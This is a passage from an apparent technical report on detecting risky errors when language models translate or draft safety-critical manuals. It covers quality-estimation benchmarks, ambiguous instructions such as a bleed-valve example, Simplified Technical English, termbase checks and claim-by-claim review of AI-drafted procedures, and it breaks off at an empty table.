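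The main experiment looked for errors in the reasoning of two small models. Each model translated 100 texts from English into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, found at least one error in 73% of one model's reasoning texts and 80% of the other's. Bilingual annotators checked a sample from the first model and confirmed 93% of the reported errors for Urdu but only half for Spanish, so the judge over-reported errors in at least one language. More than half of the confirmed errors in the Urdu reasoning did not appear in the translation, and small corrections to the reasoning had little effect on translation quality.

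The written reasoning was therefore an unreliable guide to what the model would do next. Bao and Carpuat studied reasoning errors rather than the accuracy of stated confidence, and larger current models may behave more consistently. Stated doubt is easy to obtain and could still be a reason to check a passage, but stated confidence is weak grounds for skipping one. The reasoning can have no detectable errors even when the translation is wrong, which Bao and Carpuat call a "silent translation error".

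### Separate quality-estimation models

All the measures so far depend on the model that produced the translation. A separate quality-estimation model reads the source text and the translation, and predicts how a human would judge the translation. It might catch the mistake in all ten *Splint* translations, because it can compare *Splint* with "lock pin" whatever probability the translating model gave the word. But it can miss the mistake if its training texts contained the same wrong pairing.

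Developers build such models in two ways. The first is to train a model on translations that people have already rated. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two Google models of this kind, both based on the open model Gemma 3. MetricX-25 outputs a single score for a segment. GemSpanEval lists the errors it predicts, with a severity and a category for each. It also copies some of the surrounding words, because the wrong word alone may not show where the error is. In the bleed-valve instruction, for example, "the" occurs four times.

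The alternative is to prompt a general-purpose model to rate translations, without training it further. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. They requested only a quality score for each segment, without a list of errors or a justification, and sent up to 20 segments at a time to save money.

The choice of method often depends on what the supplier of the translation model makes available.

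| Measure | What it needs | Possible through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Probability of each chosen token | Only if the interface returns it |
| Entropy | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Usually only an estimate from the top few tokens |
| Dropout variance | The model itself, with dropout layers | No |
| Disagreement by exact wording | Several translations of each segment | Yes |
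| Semantic entropy | Several translations, and a model to group them | Yes, in the version that counts samples |
| Stated confidence | One extra question or instruction | Yes |
| Separate quality estimation | Source text and translation only | Yes |

Some versions of semantic entropy weight each sample by its probability instead of counting all samples equally. *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses such a version, which requires an interface that returns the probability of each whole answer.

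### Results from the WMT competitions

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition that compares automatic quality scores with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs with deliberately difficult texts. The texts were stories, news, social media posts and video transcripts, so the results may not hold for manuals.

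Language models were good at judging which translation system was better overall. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this best, scoring 0.849 on a scale where 1 means full agreement with human judgements. But flags depend on judging individual segments, and GPT-4.1 scored only 0.489 at that. The best entry that worked without a reference translation reached 0.533. Simple measures of similarity to a human reference scored higher, at up to 0.558, but they can't be used on a new manual because it has no reference translation.

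In 2025, the organisers included a scoring model that reads only the translation, to check whether the task was too easy. It scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above both GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi, a widely used quality-estimation model. Without the source text, a model cannot detect a fluent error such as "0.5 bar" becoming "5 bar". Similar scores from systems that do read the source are therefore weak evidence that they would detect such an error.

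Finding the exact words that were wrong was harder still. The best systems reached only 9 to 13% on a combined measure of recall and precision, against 47% for a second human annotator, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). For Czech–German, Lavie and colleagues report that the entry with the highest recall covered 20% of the text that the first annotator marked as wrong, and only 12% of what it marked was wrong. The second annotator reached 41% and 30%, so even two people reading the same translation disagreed about most of the marks.

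The 2026 results look considerably better for scoring segments. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces the official scores for eight language pairs. Without a reference, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a segment-level correlation of 0.736 with human judgements, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.735. COMETKiwi reached 0.426, and the best older measure that uses a reference reached 0.610. The organisers changed the human rating method, the references and the agreement calculation between 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 0.489 to 0.736 does not directly measure progress. But general-purpose models trailed the reference-based measures on segments in 2025 and were clearly ahead of them in 2026.

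Tencent's own scoring system also uses language models as judges, and the team compared it with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The system's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points out of 100 over ten runs, compared with 15.6 for the annotators' scores. Yet the system picked the better of two translations only 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators. As with the ten identical *Splint* translations, repeating the measurement showed that the system was consistent but not that it was right.

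WMT26 (2026) also added a task closer to what publishers need, which is to decide whether a segment is free of errors and can be published without human work. The percentage of correct decisions would be a misleading score. If 95 of 100 segments are error-free, a system that approves everything is right 95% of the time but misses all five segments with errors. WMT26 therefore ranks systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which that system would score 0.

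To make such a decision, a company has to set a threshold that turns a continuous score into a yes or no. Garland and Berger found that two systems with similar overall performance can respond very differently to a change in threshold. They preferred a system whose results stayed fairly stable over a range of thresholds, even if its best result was slightly lower, because a threshold that works on last year's texts may not suit new ones. A publisher can reduce that risk by setting the threshold using translations of its own manuals that its reviewers have already checked.

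## Sentences in the original with more than one reading

A sentence is ambiguous when it has more than one reading and a reader who knows the context still cannot tell which one the writer meant. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) proposed this definition for software requirements in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*. Context matters because almost every sentence would be ambiguous to a reader who knew nothing about the subject.

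A model that translates "lock pin" as *Splint* lacks knowledge, which better training or a good termbase can supply. But even a translator with a perfect command of both languages would not know how the conditions in the bleed-valve instruction group. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025) treats such doubt as irreducible. One of its test sentences is "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair". Spanish normally marks the mechanic as a man or a woman, and the English doesn't indicate which. Asking the writer would resolve the doubt, which more training could not do.

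### Two readings of the bleed-valve instruction

The example sentence from the invented manual was:

> Do not open the bleed valve until the pressure is below 0.5 bar and the fan has stopped or the lock pin is installed.

On the strict reading, the pressure must always be below 0.5 bar, and in addition either the fan has stopped or the pin is in place. On the loose reading, the pin is enough by itself. With P for low pressure, F for a stopped fan and L for an installed lock pin, the technician may open the valve when

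strict: P and (F or L)

loose: (P and F) or L

The three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the readings agree on six. They differ on the two where the pin is installed and the pressure is still high, whether or not the fan has stopped. On the loose reading, a technician who has installed the pin may open the valve at 6 bar.

Background knowledge can support either reading. Most people would doubt that an engineer meant to allow what the loose reading allows. But if the pin fits only when the fan is already still, the strict reading makes the pin pointless, which suggests that the engineer meant the loose one. A programmer might also choose the loose reading, because most programming languages group "and" before "or". Any of these arguments could convince a translator of the wrong reading.

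### Common types in manuals

Other ambiguities in manuals are shorter and easier to overlook. The rotary switch example below comes from the *AeroSafety World* article on Simplified Technical English, and the other examples are invented.

| Cause | Instruction | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of "not" | Do not remove the cover and disconnect the cable. | Do neither, or leave the cover on and disconnect the cable |
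| Unclear pronoun | Remove the pump from the housing and clean it. | Clean the pump, or clean the housing |
| Stacked nouns | Close the backup pump valve. | The valve on the backup pump, or the backup valve on the pump |
| Omitted verb | Rotary switch to INPUT. | Move the switch to INPUT, or check that it is already there |
| Missing unit | Tighten the bolt to 25. | 25 newton metres, or 25 pound-feet (about 34 newton metres) |

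Some ambiguities are obvious only to a specialist. Kamsties and colleagues discuss a requirement to shut off a tank's pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level varies continually, so the condition could refer to the mean, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that engineers often use) or the minimum over those four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing they had made a choice. If large, rapid waves repeatedly brought the level below 100 metres for a moment, the pumps would keep running even when the average level was dangerously high.

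Ambiguity may depend on technical knowledge more often than on grammar. Kamsties and colleagues cite one requirements document with four purely linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on knowledge of the system or its field. A model that checks only for suspicious grammar would miss most of the second kind.

### How Simplified Technical English prevents ambiguity

Aircraft makers developed Simplified Technical English (STE) because their customers had trouble with the manuals. According to STEMG's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some manufacturers wrote in American English and others in British English, and several had writers who were not native speakers. In 1979 European airlines asked the industry to look into a shared controlled language. A working group began in 1983 and published its first guide in 1986.

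The current version, ASD-STE100 Issue 9, came out in January 2025. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each generally with one meaning and one part of speech, according to ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard. Companies add their own technical nouns and verbs. Zambrini reports in *ASD-STE100 Issue 9* that the editors added no rules but reworded 31 existing ones and updated 555 dictionary entries.

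Three of the rules show how STE removes alternative readings. Their wording follows *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, an unofficial summary by the makers of a checking program. The first pair of sentences comes from ASD's *Simplified Technical English* (2017), an extract from an earlier issue of the standard, and the last pair is invented.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use approved words only with their approved meanings (1.3) | Follow the safety instructions. | Obey the safety instructions. |
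| Do not omit words to shorten a sentence (4.2) | Rotary switch to INPUT. | Set the rotary switch to INPUT. |
| Use the "-ing" form of a verb only in technical nouns (3.5) | Remove the sensor using the adapter. | Use the adapter to remove the sensor. |

In Simplified Technical English (STE), "follow" means only "come after". STE also restricts "-ing" verb forms, which helps prevent ambiguity in sentences such as "Remove the sensor using the adapter", where "using the adapter" could describe either the method of removal or the sensor.

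Rule 4.3, which requires a vertical list for complex text, is the most useful one for the bleed-valve instruction. A writer who means the strict reading could put:

> Do not open the bleed valve until these two conditions are correct:
> 1. The pressure is below 0.5 bar.
> 2. The fan is stopped or the lock pin is installed.

A writer who means the loose reading could put:

> Before you open the bleed valve, make sure that one of these two conditions is correct:
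> 1. The pressure is below 0.5 bar and the fan is stopped.
> 2. The lock pin is installed.

Both lists are clear, but the engineer can have meant only one of them. If a publisher asks a language model to convert an old manual to STE, the model has to choose one, and the converted manual will not show that there was a choice. Kamsties and colleagues describe the same problem when engineers translate requirements into a formal notation, where an engineer who misreads an ambiguous requirement produces one that is unambiguous but wrong.

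### What the rules cannot prevent

STE limits sentences in procedures to 20 words, and the original bleed-valve sentence has 24. But a writer can shorten it and keep the ambiguity:

> If the pressure is below 0.5 bar and the fan is off or the pin is installed, open the valve.

This version has exactly 20 words and puts the conditions first, as STE recommends. "Backup pump valve" also stays within the limit of three nouns in a row. A writer who sees only one reading of this version will not think it complex enough to need a list. The pump requirement is ambiguous even though its words are simple.

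Checking software helps with only part of this. The term checker behind the rule summary finds contractions such as "don't" but not omitted words, and according to STEMG's white paper, the accuracy of AI checks for STE varies. STEMG also expects writers to have good technical knowledge of the equipment and advanced English. The Buffalo task-card study found no consistent benefit from Simplified English abroad, but it measured general comprehension, not ambiguity.

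*A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) describes a stricter language than STE, Attempto Controlled English, in which every sentence has exactly one translation into formal logic. According to the survey, STE is considerably more precise than ordinary English, but a computer still cannot interpret it reliably. The more precise languages in the survey tended to sound less natural and limit what writers could express. A manual has to explain almost anything about a machine to people with no training in the language, so some ambiguity will probably remain even in careful STE.

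### How a model can detect ambiguity

Asking readers whether a sentence is ambiguous does not help much, because people who have misunderstood it usually don't know there is another reading. Kamsties and colleagues consider it most effective to have several people interpret the same requirement separately and then compare their answers, but they say this is practical only for small sets. Language models could make the comparison practical for a whole manual.

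The model first writes out the possible readings as separate, unambiguous sentences. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes this as the first step shared by a family of methods for measuring uncertainty caused by ambiguity. Its prompt lets the model reply that no clarification is needed, which discourages invented readings. When a passage lacks information, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) has the model describe the missing fact and list up to four mutually exclusive possibilities, each with a probability. For "Tighten the bolt to 25", the missing fact would be the unit.

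The next step is to test whether the readings lead to different actions. Programmers can do this by running code. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) has a model write many programs from one description and groups them by meaning. Getting several groups suggests that the description is ambiguous. For a manual, the model can list the situations a technician might face and work out what each reading would permit, as with the eight combinations for the bleed valve. If the readings permit the same actions in every situation, the model doesn't need to show a flag.

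Where the readings conflict, the AI can ask the author about the difference with a question such as "May a technician open the bleed valve above 0.5 bar if the lock pin is installed?" An engineer can answer that in a few seconds without thinking about grammar. "Please clarify the scope of 'or'" would take longer to answer and might produce another ambiguous sentence.

Some evidence suggests that models can ask about ambiguous wording. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and a language model following instructions to build structures from blocks. People rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly, though the confusion sometimes led to questions later. The model asked about the phrase "the previous one" immediately and offered both possible meanings.

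### Whether models notice ambiguity unprompted

Most experiments suggest that models usually choose one reading and carry on. The experiment closest to a manual is *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, which used 2,414 ambiguous Chinese sentences and 3,298 similar unambiguous ones. When twelve open models had to answer only yes or no to whether a sentence was ambiguous, many did little better than guessing. Reasoning step by step made their answers more balanced but did not solve the problem.

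One sentence in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* could mean either "all damaged machinery and equipment" or "completely damaged machinery and equipment". The model Qwen3-32B wrote out both readings, rated the first as more natural, and labelled the sentence unambiguous. The paper calls this premature resolution. In a manual, the choice could determine whether a technician scraps every damaged part or only those beyond repair. In other cases the model missed the second reading, or marked a sentence as ambiguous when people would read it only one way.

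The translation test, which sampled 50 English translations of each sentence, shows how training can hide uncertainty about a sentence's meaning. The table shows how two sizes of Qwen3 translated one short phrase before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The remaining translations were poor or had other meanings.

| Model | "The cat that protects its owner" | "Protect the owner's cat" |
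|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before tuning | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, after tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before tuning | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3-14B, after tuning | 0% | 100% |

After tuning, each model gave the same reading every time, as in the *Splint* example, but comparing the two models would reveal the ambiguity immediately. This comparison takes little effort, but it fails when every model gives the same common reading, as almost all did for a sentence they translated as "It protects the weak". Sampling was also least sensitive to sentences with missing information, so it would be a poor way to find a missing unit.

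Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a similar mismatch in specialised translation models. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. A model that was accurate when the English made a person's gender clear was not necessarily more uncertain when the English left it unspecified. A publisher therefore cannot assume that the most accurate translation model is also the best at detecting ambiguity.

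A model's internal activity may still contain information about whether a sentence is ambiguous. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on this activity could reliably separate ambiguous sentences from clear ones. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but when asked to answer them, they typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time. Even the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases.

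The models in that study labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so a simple instruction to flag ambiguity could produce a lot of false alarms. They also asked even fewer clarifying questions when they had supporting passages to read, so a publisher who supplies the whole manual as context may get better translations but fewer warnings. Su and Cardie suspect that the models' training rewards answering more than asking.

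More recent research agents, which search the web and write long reports, behave similarly. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4, on requests with details removed. Most often, the agents did not detect that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. Their citations were about as accurate as before, but the reports met the users' needs less well, so checking the citations would not have exposed the misunderstanding.

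None of these experiments used safety-critical manuals, and most of the models were small or are now old. The best models of late 2026 may recognise more ambiguities, but both old and newer systems fail to ask about them. The practical solution is to search for other readings in a separate task rather than rely on the translating model to mention them.

### Asking, preserving or choosing the safer reading

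Only asking the author can establish what the engineer meant. The answer can also be used to correct the English manual and every translation made from it. But asking causes delay, since the author may work for another company and the manufacturer may already have locked the text. Authors will also stop answering if most of the questions are trivial, so the test of whether the readings lead to different actions should come first.

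Another option is to preserve the ambiguity. German can reproduce the bleed-valve instruction with *und* and *oder* and leave both readings open. This is faithful to the original and keeps a translator's guess out of the manual, but the technician must then work out which reading is correct. Sometimes the target language makes preserving the ambiguity impossible. In "Remove the pump from the housing and clean it", German needs *sie* if "it" means the pump (*die Pumpe*) and *es* if it means the housing (*das Gehäuse*). Preserving the ambiguity is reasonable when the author intended it, or in a draft until the question is answered.

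Choosing the strict reading for the bleed valve would never permit an opening that the engineer meant to forbid, because the loose reading permits every opening that the strict one does. But if the engineer meant that the pin makes it safe to release pressure, the strict reading leaves the technician with a machine at 6 bar and no permitted way to empty it through that valve. For the bolt, there may be no safer reading, since too little torque can let it work loose and too much can break it.

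Choosing the safer reading also makes the translation differ from the original. Stating the assumption does not guarantee a good result. In three of four conditions, Wen and colleagues found that answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. The agents may have noticed the hardest cases, so the comparison does not show that stating an assumption does harm. A stated assumption still gives the reviewer something to check, unlike a silent choice.

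For an instruction like the one about the bleed valve, the publisher should ask the engineer which reading is correct and hold the sentence back until the engineer answers. If the manual must be published before then, someone who knows the machine should check that the strict wording leaves the technician a safe way to release the pressure, then approve it as a temporary measure.

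## Wrong technical terms in fluent text

After an engineer has settled which conditions in the bleed-valve instruction belong together, the translator still needs the right German name for the valve. Terminology risk is the risk that a fluent sentence names the wrong part, action or substance. It also includes using two names for one part in the same manual, because a technician may then search for a second part that does not exist.

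Wrong terms are a separate problem from ambiguity and low confidence, because they can appear when the source text is clear and the model is confident. "Bleed valve" can refer to several devices, but anyone with the machine's drawings knows which one the writer meant. A model can be highly confident in *Splint*, the wrong German word for "lock pin". It can also alternate between the two correct names, *Sicherungsstift* and *Sperrstift*, in which case each sentence is right but the finished manual has two names for one pin. Comparing the output with the termbase and the rest of the manual can catch both mistakes.

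### German names for a bleed valve

In English, "bleed valve" can mean devices that do quite different jobs. In hydraulics, it removes undissolved air from the fluid and has to sit at the highest point of the system, according to *Bleed valve (Hy), exhaust valve (PN)*, a glossary entry by the hydraulic component maker HAWE. On a jet engine, a bleed valve controls air from the compressor. Some supply the cabin and the de-icing system, while others release air to prevent surge, a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor.

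German technical texts use different words for venting trapped pressure and for air supplied by an engine. A venting valve is an *Entlüftungsventil*, as in Festo's data sheet for the *Schnell-Entlüftungsventil SE-1/8-B*, a quick-venting valve for compressed-air systems. Scholz's *Pneumatikversorgung*, a set of lecture notes on aircraft systems, uses *Zapfluft* for the air an engine supplies and adds "bleed air" in brackets. The valve in the example instruction releases trapped pressure, so it should be an *Entlüftungsventil*. A name beginning with *Zapfluft* would send the technician to an engine's air supply, which in the Airbus A321 reaches about 400 °C before a cooler brings it down to 200 °C.

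Patent titles mix the German terms for "bleed valve". The European Patent Office's *Quiet Bleed Valve for Gas Turbine Engine* (2018) and *Bleed Valve with Reduced Noise* (2023) both use *Entlüftungsventil* ("venting valve") in their German titles, although both valves belong to gas turbines. The same office's *A bleed valve arrangement* (2013) uses *Abblasventileinheit*, from *abblasen*, "to blow off". A model trained on such texts learns from examples that pair the same English term with different German terms, sometimes using the venting term where an aircraft manual might need another.

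One compressor valve, called an *Abblaseventil* in German, has four English names. The European Patent Office's *Vent valve for a compressor, especially for a dual flux jet engine* (2004) uses "vent valve" in the English title and "bleed valve" in the abstract. The English description on Google Patents, apparently a machine translation of the European Patent Office's *Abblaseventil eines Verdichters, insbesondere für ein Zweistrahl-Flugtriebwerk*, alternates between "blow-off valve" and "relief valve". Engineers normally use "relief valve" for a safety valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. A careful reader can tell that both names refer to the same valve only because its number in the drawing, 5, follows each of them.

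Scholz leaves "crossbleed valve" in English. SUST's *Summarischer Bericht HB-JVN*, a German-language report by Swiss accident investigators on an airliner that lost its bleed air in 2017, does the same with "engine bleed valve", the valve that admits engine air to the aircraft's systems. A model could translate that term by joining *Zapfluft* and *Ventil* to form *Zapfluftventil*. Any German technician would understand the compound, and some manuals may well use it, but someone should confirm it before publication.

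### From termbase lookup to flag

The software first has to find the technical terms in the source text. It should compare dictionary forms, so that "valves" matches an entry for "valve", and prefer the longest match, so it treats "bleed valve cap" as one part. This method finds only terms already in the termbase. A language model can list the other part names, substances and actions in the text, though it may miss some.

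Next, the software looks up each term together with the product and the system it belongs to. The same term can then have one entry for a hydraulic press and another for a gas turbine.

The third step is to check that the approved translation appears in the target text in the right grammatical form. A plain search for *Absperrhahn* (shut-off cock) would miss its plural, *Absperrhähne*, and raise a false alarm. If a sentence names two valves, a translation that swaps them still contains both approved terms, so the software has to match each name to its place in the sentence, or at least send such sentences to the reviewer.

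Finally, the software compares all the translations of a term across the manual. In its terminology competition, WMT (2026) measures consistency as the percentage of deviations from the most consistent translation. If "bleed valve" occurs 40 times and the German has *Entlüftungsventil* 36 times, *Abblaseventil* three times and just *Ventil* once, four of the 40 deviate, or 10%. The single *Ventil* may be harmless shorthand, but *Abblaseventil* could send a technician to another part. The software should also check whether the same German term is used for different English ones, because using *Entlüftungsventil* for both "bleed valve" and "relief valve" makes two parts look like one.

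The results call for different decisions, so the flags should have different labels.

| Flag | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The termbase has no entry | "Lock pin" has no entry, and the model wrote *Sicherungsstift* |
| Competing terms | The termbase or the manual has several translations | *Entlüftungsventil* and *Abblaseventil* for "bleed valve" |
| Newly coined term | There is no entry, and the model's word appears in none of the company's earlier texts | *Zapfluftventil* |
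| Departure from the termbase | An approved translation exists, but the model used another word | The entry has *Sicherungsstift*, and the model wrote *Splint* |

The termbase manager can usually resolve a missing term by approving the model's word and recording it for later manuals. Choosing between competing terms requires someone who knows which part the writer meant. A newly coined word deserves more suspicion than an established one because a technician may be unable to find it on a drawing or in a parts list. If the model departs from an approved term, the software can prompt it to try again before alerting anyone.

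The software should raise one flag for each term and list the affected sentences. If "lock pin" has no entry, the reviewer has one question to answer, even if the term appears in 40 sentences. A reviewer who saw 40 identical flags would learn to click past them.

### The WMT terminology competitions

WMT has held terminology competitions in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. In the sentence-level part of the 2025 competition, systems translated from English into German, Spanish and Russian. Each system was tested with no dictionary, with a small dictionary of the technical terms each sentence needed, and with a dictionary of words drawn at random from the text. The random words were a control to show whether specialist terms helped more than an arbitrary list of translations.

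*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) reports that the two top-ranked systems used the prescribed translations 99.1% and 98.2% of the time. Small models did much worse on real terms. In *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025), two general-purpose models with about four billion parameters used the prescribed translations for only 40 to 55% of real terms, but for 77 to 96% of random words. Most of the random words were ordinary ones that a model would probably translate in the prescribed way without help. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little if it mixes everyday words with part names.

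The 2026 competition was closer to the work on a real manual. Systems received documents of about 2,000 words and one dictionary for the whole collection, so they had to identify which entries applied. The dictionary track covered engineering texts from Spanish into Basque, and engineering and medical texts from English into Polish. Basque and Polish both inflect nouns heavily, and the organisers checked whether the terms were grammatical in context. A second track, which also included financial texts from Chinese into English, supplied sample translations instead of a dictionary. This is similar to working for a company that has old bilingual manuals but no termbase.

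Twenty-two systems entered the dictionary track. The table shows the share of terms for which four of the eight best systems, and the human reference translation, used the prescribed wording.

| Translation | Average | English–Polish | Spanish–Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| HW-TSC | 95.3% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| TaT | 94.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
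| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

The languages, the length of the texts and the form of the dictionary all changed in 2026, so the lower top score that year does not mean that systems got worse. Five systems followed the Polish dictionary more closely than the human translation did, but a departure from the dictionary is not always an error. The human translator may have replaced a repeated term with a pronoun or chosen wording that suited the sentence better, and the matching software may have missed some correct forms.

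This affects how many flags a reviewer would see. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 3,300 English–Turkish sentence pairs from science and engineering with 10,157 expert-validated term pairs, about three per sentence. At that density, a manual of 10,000 segments would contain about 30,000 terms. There would be roughly 1,300 departures at the best average score in 2026, and about 1,100 at the human reference's score. These rough figures suggest that most departures in a good translation could be harmless. Grouping them by term would make them much quicker to review.

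Missed lookups are harder to deal with because they raise no flag. Before translating, Liao and Melero's system narrows the dictionary to the entries that occur in each part of the document. If it fails to recognise an inflected term, the model never receives the approved translation, and a check that relies on the same lookup will also miss the term. The organisers evidently met this problem too, since the programme on the machine translation website Machine Translate lists their findings as "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Publishers should therefore use a different method to find terms for checking than for translating, even if it produces some extra flags.

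Editing a translation to raise its quality-estimation score can make its terminology worse. In Liao and Melero's test documents, "boot lid" and "trunk lid" had the same prescribed Polish translation, *klapa bagażnika*, so a faithful translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" repeated the term. Changing the second one to *pokrywa bagażnika* read better and scored 0.13 higher on the quality-estimation model COMETKiwi, but it gave one part two names. Liao and Melero accepted an edit only if it raised the COMETKiwi score without lowering the document's term accuracy. A publisher that lets a model edit its translations should likewise check the terms again afterwards. Better still, the writer could use one name for the lid in the English, as one-word-one-meaning rules require.

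### When the approved translation is wrong

Suppose a company makes both gas turbines and hydraulic presses, and someone working on a turbine enters *Abblaseventil* as the approved term for "bleed valve". If the software uses this entry for a press manual, the model writes *Abblaseventil* in all 40 places. The check finds the approved term each time, so it flags nothing. The reviewer might have questioned a strange word chosen by the model but has good reason to trust an approved term.

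A model that follows its termbase closely will reproduce a wrong entry more reliably than one that follows it loosely. *GLOSS-MT* (2026) describes a way to measure this, in which the same model translates a text once with its dictionary, once without it, and once with a false dictionary that gives each term the translation of another. The false translations are real terms that appear neither in the source text nor in the other two outputs for that passage, so they can only have come from the dictionary. The main test uses 300 Bible passages, translated from English into Asante Twi, a language of Ghana, with 2,766 dictionary terms. A publisher could run the same experiment on one of its manuals. A high share of false terms in the output would confirm that the model follows the termbase, and also that it would reproduce a wrong entry.

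Bad reference material can mislead stronger models too. *Exposing the Cracks* (2025) gave models misleading context for translating idioms, and even Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model at the time, did significantly worse. Tests of other models on technical terms from the 2023 WMT competition showed a similar trend. Newer models may be better at rejecting an absurd entry, but *Abblaseventil* is a real valve with a plausible name, and a model may have no drawing to check it against.

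The problem is older than language models. *Dynamic Terminology Integration for COVID-19 and other Emerging Domains* (2021), on the first WMT terminology competition, found faults in the supplied lists and concluded that a term collection has to be better than the translation system it is meant to improve. That standard has become demanding, because a list that an overworked employee compiled ten years ago could easily be worse than a good model's own choice of words.

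One remedy is to record the product, a short definition, the part number and the approver with each termbase entry. If the software finds only an entry for another product, it should flag the term as missing and show that entry as a suggestion. The publisher can also have the model translate the manual once without the termbase and list the terms that differ between the two versions. Liao and Melero made a similar comparison to select training examples, and their earlier model missed at least one prescribed term in a little over half of the medical examples. Many of those differences must be acceptable synonyms, so a difference would be a poor reason to flag an individual sentence. The comparison could still help someone find the turbine valve in the press manual during a one-off audit of a few hundred entries.

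### Keeping the English term

When no approved translation exists, the model can keep the English term or put it in brackets after a provisional translation. Some readers prefer the English term. Liao and Melero give the example of Spanish-speaking programmers, who say "pull request" and would find the literal *solicitud de extracción* understandable but less familiar. In the Buffalo test, cards that kept the English terms worked as well as fully translated ones.

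Keeping the English term helps most when it also appears on the equipment. The Swiss report discusses cockpit messages such as "BLEED 1 LEAK", which a pilot has to recognise exactly as the display shows them. English terms need checking too. SUST writes "engine bleed valve" in one place and "engine 1 bleed air valve" in another, apparently for the same valve. Pilots and mechanics would easily work this out, but a newcomer might not.

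English alone is a poor fallback for readers who do not work in English, as the Berlin hospital staff's misreading of "cemented" on the knee implants showed. It also does not resolve any doubt about which kind of bleed valve the text means. Putting both the English and German terms in the sentence is safer for most readers if the German is probably right. If the German is wrong, the technician gets two conflicting instructions and may follow the more familiar word. A part number after the name would help more, just as the number 5 helps readers of the compressor patent. Where a wrong part could injure someone, the fallback should stay in the draft until someone has settled the term.

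### Approved phrases for standard warnings

A publisher can avoid translating standard warnings term by term by using a library of approved phrases. The library stores each complete warning with a checked translation in each language, and the software inserts the stored sentence unchanged. EU rules on chemical labels already work this way. For example, the code H280 stands for "Contains gas under pressure; may explode if heated", which has a fixed wording in every official EU language.

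A phrase library offers only exact matches, while a translation memory also offers similar sentences, which is a risk for warnings. "Do not open the valve" and "Do not open the valve under pressure" are similar enough for a translation memory to suggest one for the other, but only the second allows a technician to open the valve once the pressure has gone. The software should insert a stored warning only when the source text matches it exactly. For a near match, it should ask the author whether the difference is deliberate.

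Blanks for part names and numbers make a phrase library more useful, but they bring back some of the risk. A German warning written for *das Ventil* (the valve) needs a different article for *die Klappe* (the flap), and a wrong part name is as dangerous there as anywhere else. An error in a stored phrase also spreads to every manual that uses it. The WMT competitions test terms rather than whole phrases, so we can't tell from them how much a library reduces errors. The case for a library is mainly practical, because a qualified person can check 200 warnings in each language far more carefully than 10,000 sentences in every new manual.

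## Unsupported statements in manuals drafted by AI

Even when a language model has received drawings, test reports and specifications, it can draft a procedure containing a value or a step that appears in none of them. A reviewer can check a translated warning against the original, but a new procedure has no original. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the engineering data support each statement.

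*Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals* (Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro, 2008) reports that a technical writer usually works from engineering drawings, system descriptions and functional tests, in consultation with an engineer. A writer who cannot find a torque value can ask that engineer, but a language model can make up a plausible one.

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared AI-drafted systems-engineering documents with expert ones and found "unsubstantiated estimates" and a tendency to overspecify in the AI versions. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants followed product manuals that an AI had rewritten. One version described a lock between two parts that had no lock, and another told participants to listen for a click that never came. Some participants searched for parts that did not exist.

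### Checking a draft claim by claim

The check begins by splitting the draft into claims that can each be true or false. Suppose a model drafts this step for the invented machine with the bleed valve:

> When the pressure is below 0.5 bar, remove the four cover bolts and replace the filter. Then tighten the bolts to 25 Nm.

The software links each claim to a particular place in a drawing, test report or specification, records the document's version, and labels the claim.

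| Claim | Engineering data | Label |
|---|---|---|
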